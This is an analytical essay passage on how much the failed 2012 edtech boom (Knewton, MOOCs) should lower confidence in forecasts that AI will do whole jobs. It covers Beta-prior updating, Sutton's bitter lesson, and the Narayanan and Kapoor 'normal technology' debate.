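The argument for lowering confidence in forecasts that AI will do whole jobs is that a similar forecast failed before. In 2012 well-informed people wrongly expected enough data to produce a system able to do a whole job, and people now reason the same way from data and computing power. Forecasters call a group of similar past cases a reference class, and they use its success rate as a starting estimate before they look at the details of a new case. This guards against the belief that one's own case is special, which Ferreira plainly held about Knewton.

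One objection is that MOOCs did not learn from data. A lecture on edX was the same for its millionth viewer as for its first unless someone rewrote it. MOOC enrollment and completion figures are therefore evidence about who enrolls and who finishes, but not about what software can learn from data. I think this objection is correct, and it excludes most of the 2012 boom from the reference class.

The adaptive software does belong there, but Knewton's published models were tiny, so their modest results cannot show what a large model would have done. This objection is also sound, but Ferreira had boasted of unmatched data, and his forecast failed partly because he was wrong about whether he had the scale he needed. An outsider could have asked Knewton in 2012 how its model scored on data it had not trained on, compared with a simple method. Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues published figures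 of that kind.

The third objection is that people tell the story of the 2012 boom because it ended badly. In the autumn of that year, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a contest in labeling photographs. Its first five guesses left out the right label for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. A writer who picked that case would conclude that data and scale work very well.

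### How much one failure should count

A Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), can describe beliefs about the success rate of data-driven forecasts, an unknown number between 0 and 1. Its average, a / (a + b), is the expected success rate. Each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. An even prior, Beta(1, 1), is a starting belief that every success rate is equally likely, so the expected rate is 1/2. One failure changes it to Beta(1, 2) and lowers the expected rate to 1/3.

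The drop is large because the person knew of no other cases. Someone who has already seen 5 successes and 5 failures starts from Beta(6, 6). One more failure gives Beta(6, 7) and lowers the expected rate from 0.50 to 6/13, or about 0.46.

| Cases already known | How the 2012 failure counts | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One failure | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | One failure | 0.50 | 0.46 |
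| 5 successes, 5 failures | Half a failure, because it is only partly similar | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | Three failures: Udacity, Knewton and AltSchool | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | Not at all, because someone chose it for having failed | 0.50 | 0.50 |

It is a mistake to count the three companies as three independent failures, because they shared a period and a set of hopes, and Founders Fund backed two of them. The last row takes the objection about biased samples to its extreme. A writer who looks for a failed forecast will find one whether the true success rate is 10 percent or 90 percent, so finding one gives no information about the rate. The 2012 boom is a slightly less biased sample, because it was famous before anyone knew how it would end. A fair reader who knows a dozen or so cases might lower the expected success rate by zero to four percentage points.

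Even that applies only when nothing else is known about a forecast. Language models have a long record of their own, which should count for far more than a story about Knewton.

### What the published track records show

A better reference class would be a large set of past forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for one covering ten years or more and found little of use. Many old forecasts were too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Others could be checked, such as one from 1972 that put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, when the actual figure was about 370. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and there was seldom a simple method to compare their forecasts with. Muehlhauser also noticed that most arguments about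 long-range forecasting consist of a few hand-picked examples, prescient ones from one side and embarrassing ones from the other.

The existing retrospective studies are still of some use. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016) revisited the list in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. In a 2002 review, Richard Albright judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but that about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. In a 2013 study of technology forecasts, Shannon Fye and colleagues found that forecasts with shorter horizons and those based on quantitative methods tended to be more accurate, as did forecasts about computers and robots. Muehlhauser was not persuaded by that study's random-guessing baseline.

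On this record, a forecast that extends a measured trend in computing a few years ahead deserves more trust than the average technology forecast. Forecasts based on the scaling laws are of this type, but hardly any of the 2012 claims about learning had a measured trend behind them.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027", published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him about most things, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) they call his technical predictions "eerily accurate". They add that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he conceded this.

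### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known general case for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers build their knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first but later holds the work back, and a simpler method with far more computing overtakes it. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

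Much of the history of tutoring software fits Sutton's view. Cognitive Tutor's developers wrote out expert rules with great effort, and general-purpose chatbots now produce hints without such rules. On that view, the 2012 founders had the right idea but too little computing.

The adaptive learning and MOOC companies were not short of computing power. Sutton's argument rests on the falling price of computing, but cheaper computing does not fill the gaps in students' records. Search also needs a way to try out many options. A chess program can play out millions of lines and see who wins, but no program can try a lesson on a real student and then undo it, and simulated students are an unreliable substitute. In the experiments on choosing lessons, the learned rules that did best used theories of memory, the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton expects to lose in the end. Sutton could reply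 that such knowledge usually helps at an early stage, and the evidence so far can't settle whether that is the case here.

Sutton's list is also hand-picked and includes only successes, so success rates estimated from it don't mean much. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, its four successes in chess, Go, speech and vision give an expected success rate of 5/6, or 0.83, and adding the 2012 failure lowers it to 5/7, or 0.71.

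### Capability and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the models will keep getting better, but they expect the large economic effects to take decades because each stage between laboratory and society has its own speed limit. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, describes four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model. Innovation turns it into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the slower change in habits, organizations and laws that lets people benefit from it.

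*AI as Normal Technology* argues that benchmarks measure methods, though people mistake them for measures of applications. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people taking the bar exam, but the paper argues that this reveals very little about whether it can practice law, because the exam stresses knowledge of the subject over skills that are harder to test. Knowledge tracing had the same problem, since a model's AUC revealed very little about whether it could help students learn.

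Their evidence on use resembles the Khanmigo records. Narayanan's slides show that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users tried them on a given day. That share rose sharply in August 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing the reasoning mode automatically. When Khan Academy set Khanmigo's chat window to open by itself, students wrote no more than before. The difference may be that GPT-5's users had nothing further to do, while the students still had to think and type.

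Radiology is the standard example of a field where capable software did not replace workers. Hinton said in 2016 that "People should stop training radiologists now", a forecast he has since withdrawn. The magazine Prospect reported in June 2025 that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. One rich hospital is a small sample, but software that reads scans well clearly did not replace the radiologists there.

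The main reply, from the AI Futures Project, which produced "AI 2027", is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving its own design, in a loop that ends with models capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the limits lie outside the technology, in regulation and in the habits of people and organizations, so a better design can't remove them. However, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, holds that the framework is right only "unless and until" some discontinuity such as self-improvement arrives. They also decline to describe 2035 or 2045 in any detail, which makes the thesis hard to prove wrong. Two of their predictions are concrete, though undated: AI will not meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to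 act against their own interests.

Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to using electricity and the internet as the reference class for AI, much as a defender of AI forecasts would object to using MOOCs.

Neither side has to be right about every kind of work. A tutor fails if it can't get a student to try, and self-improvement would help only if it produced a tutor that students wanted to answer. A company that needs a working program doesn't depend on a student's effort. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction about misuse, conceding that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption is good evidence about schools and hospitals, but much weaker evidence about jobs that one willing person can hand to a machine.
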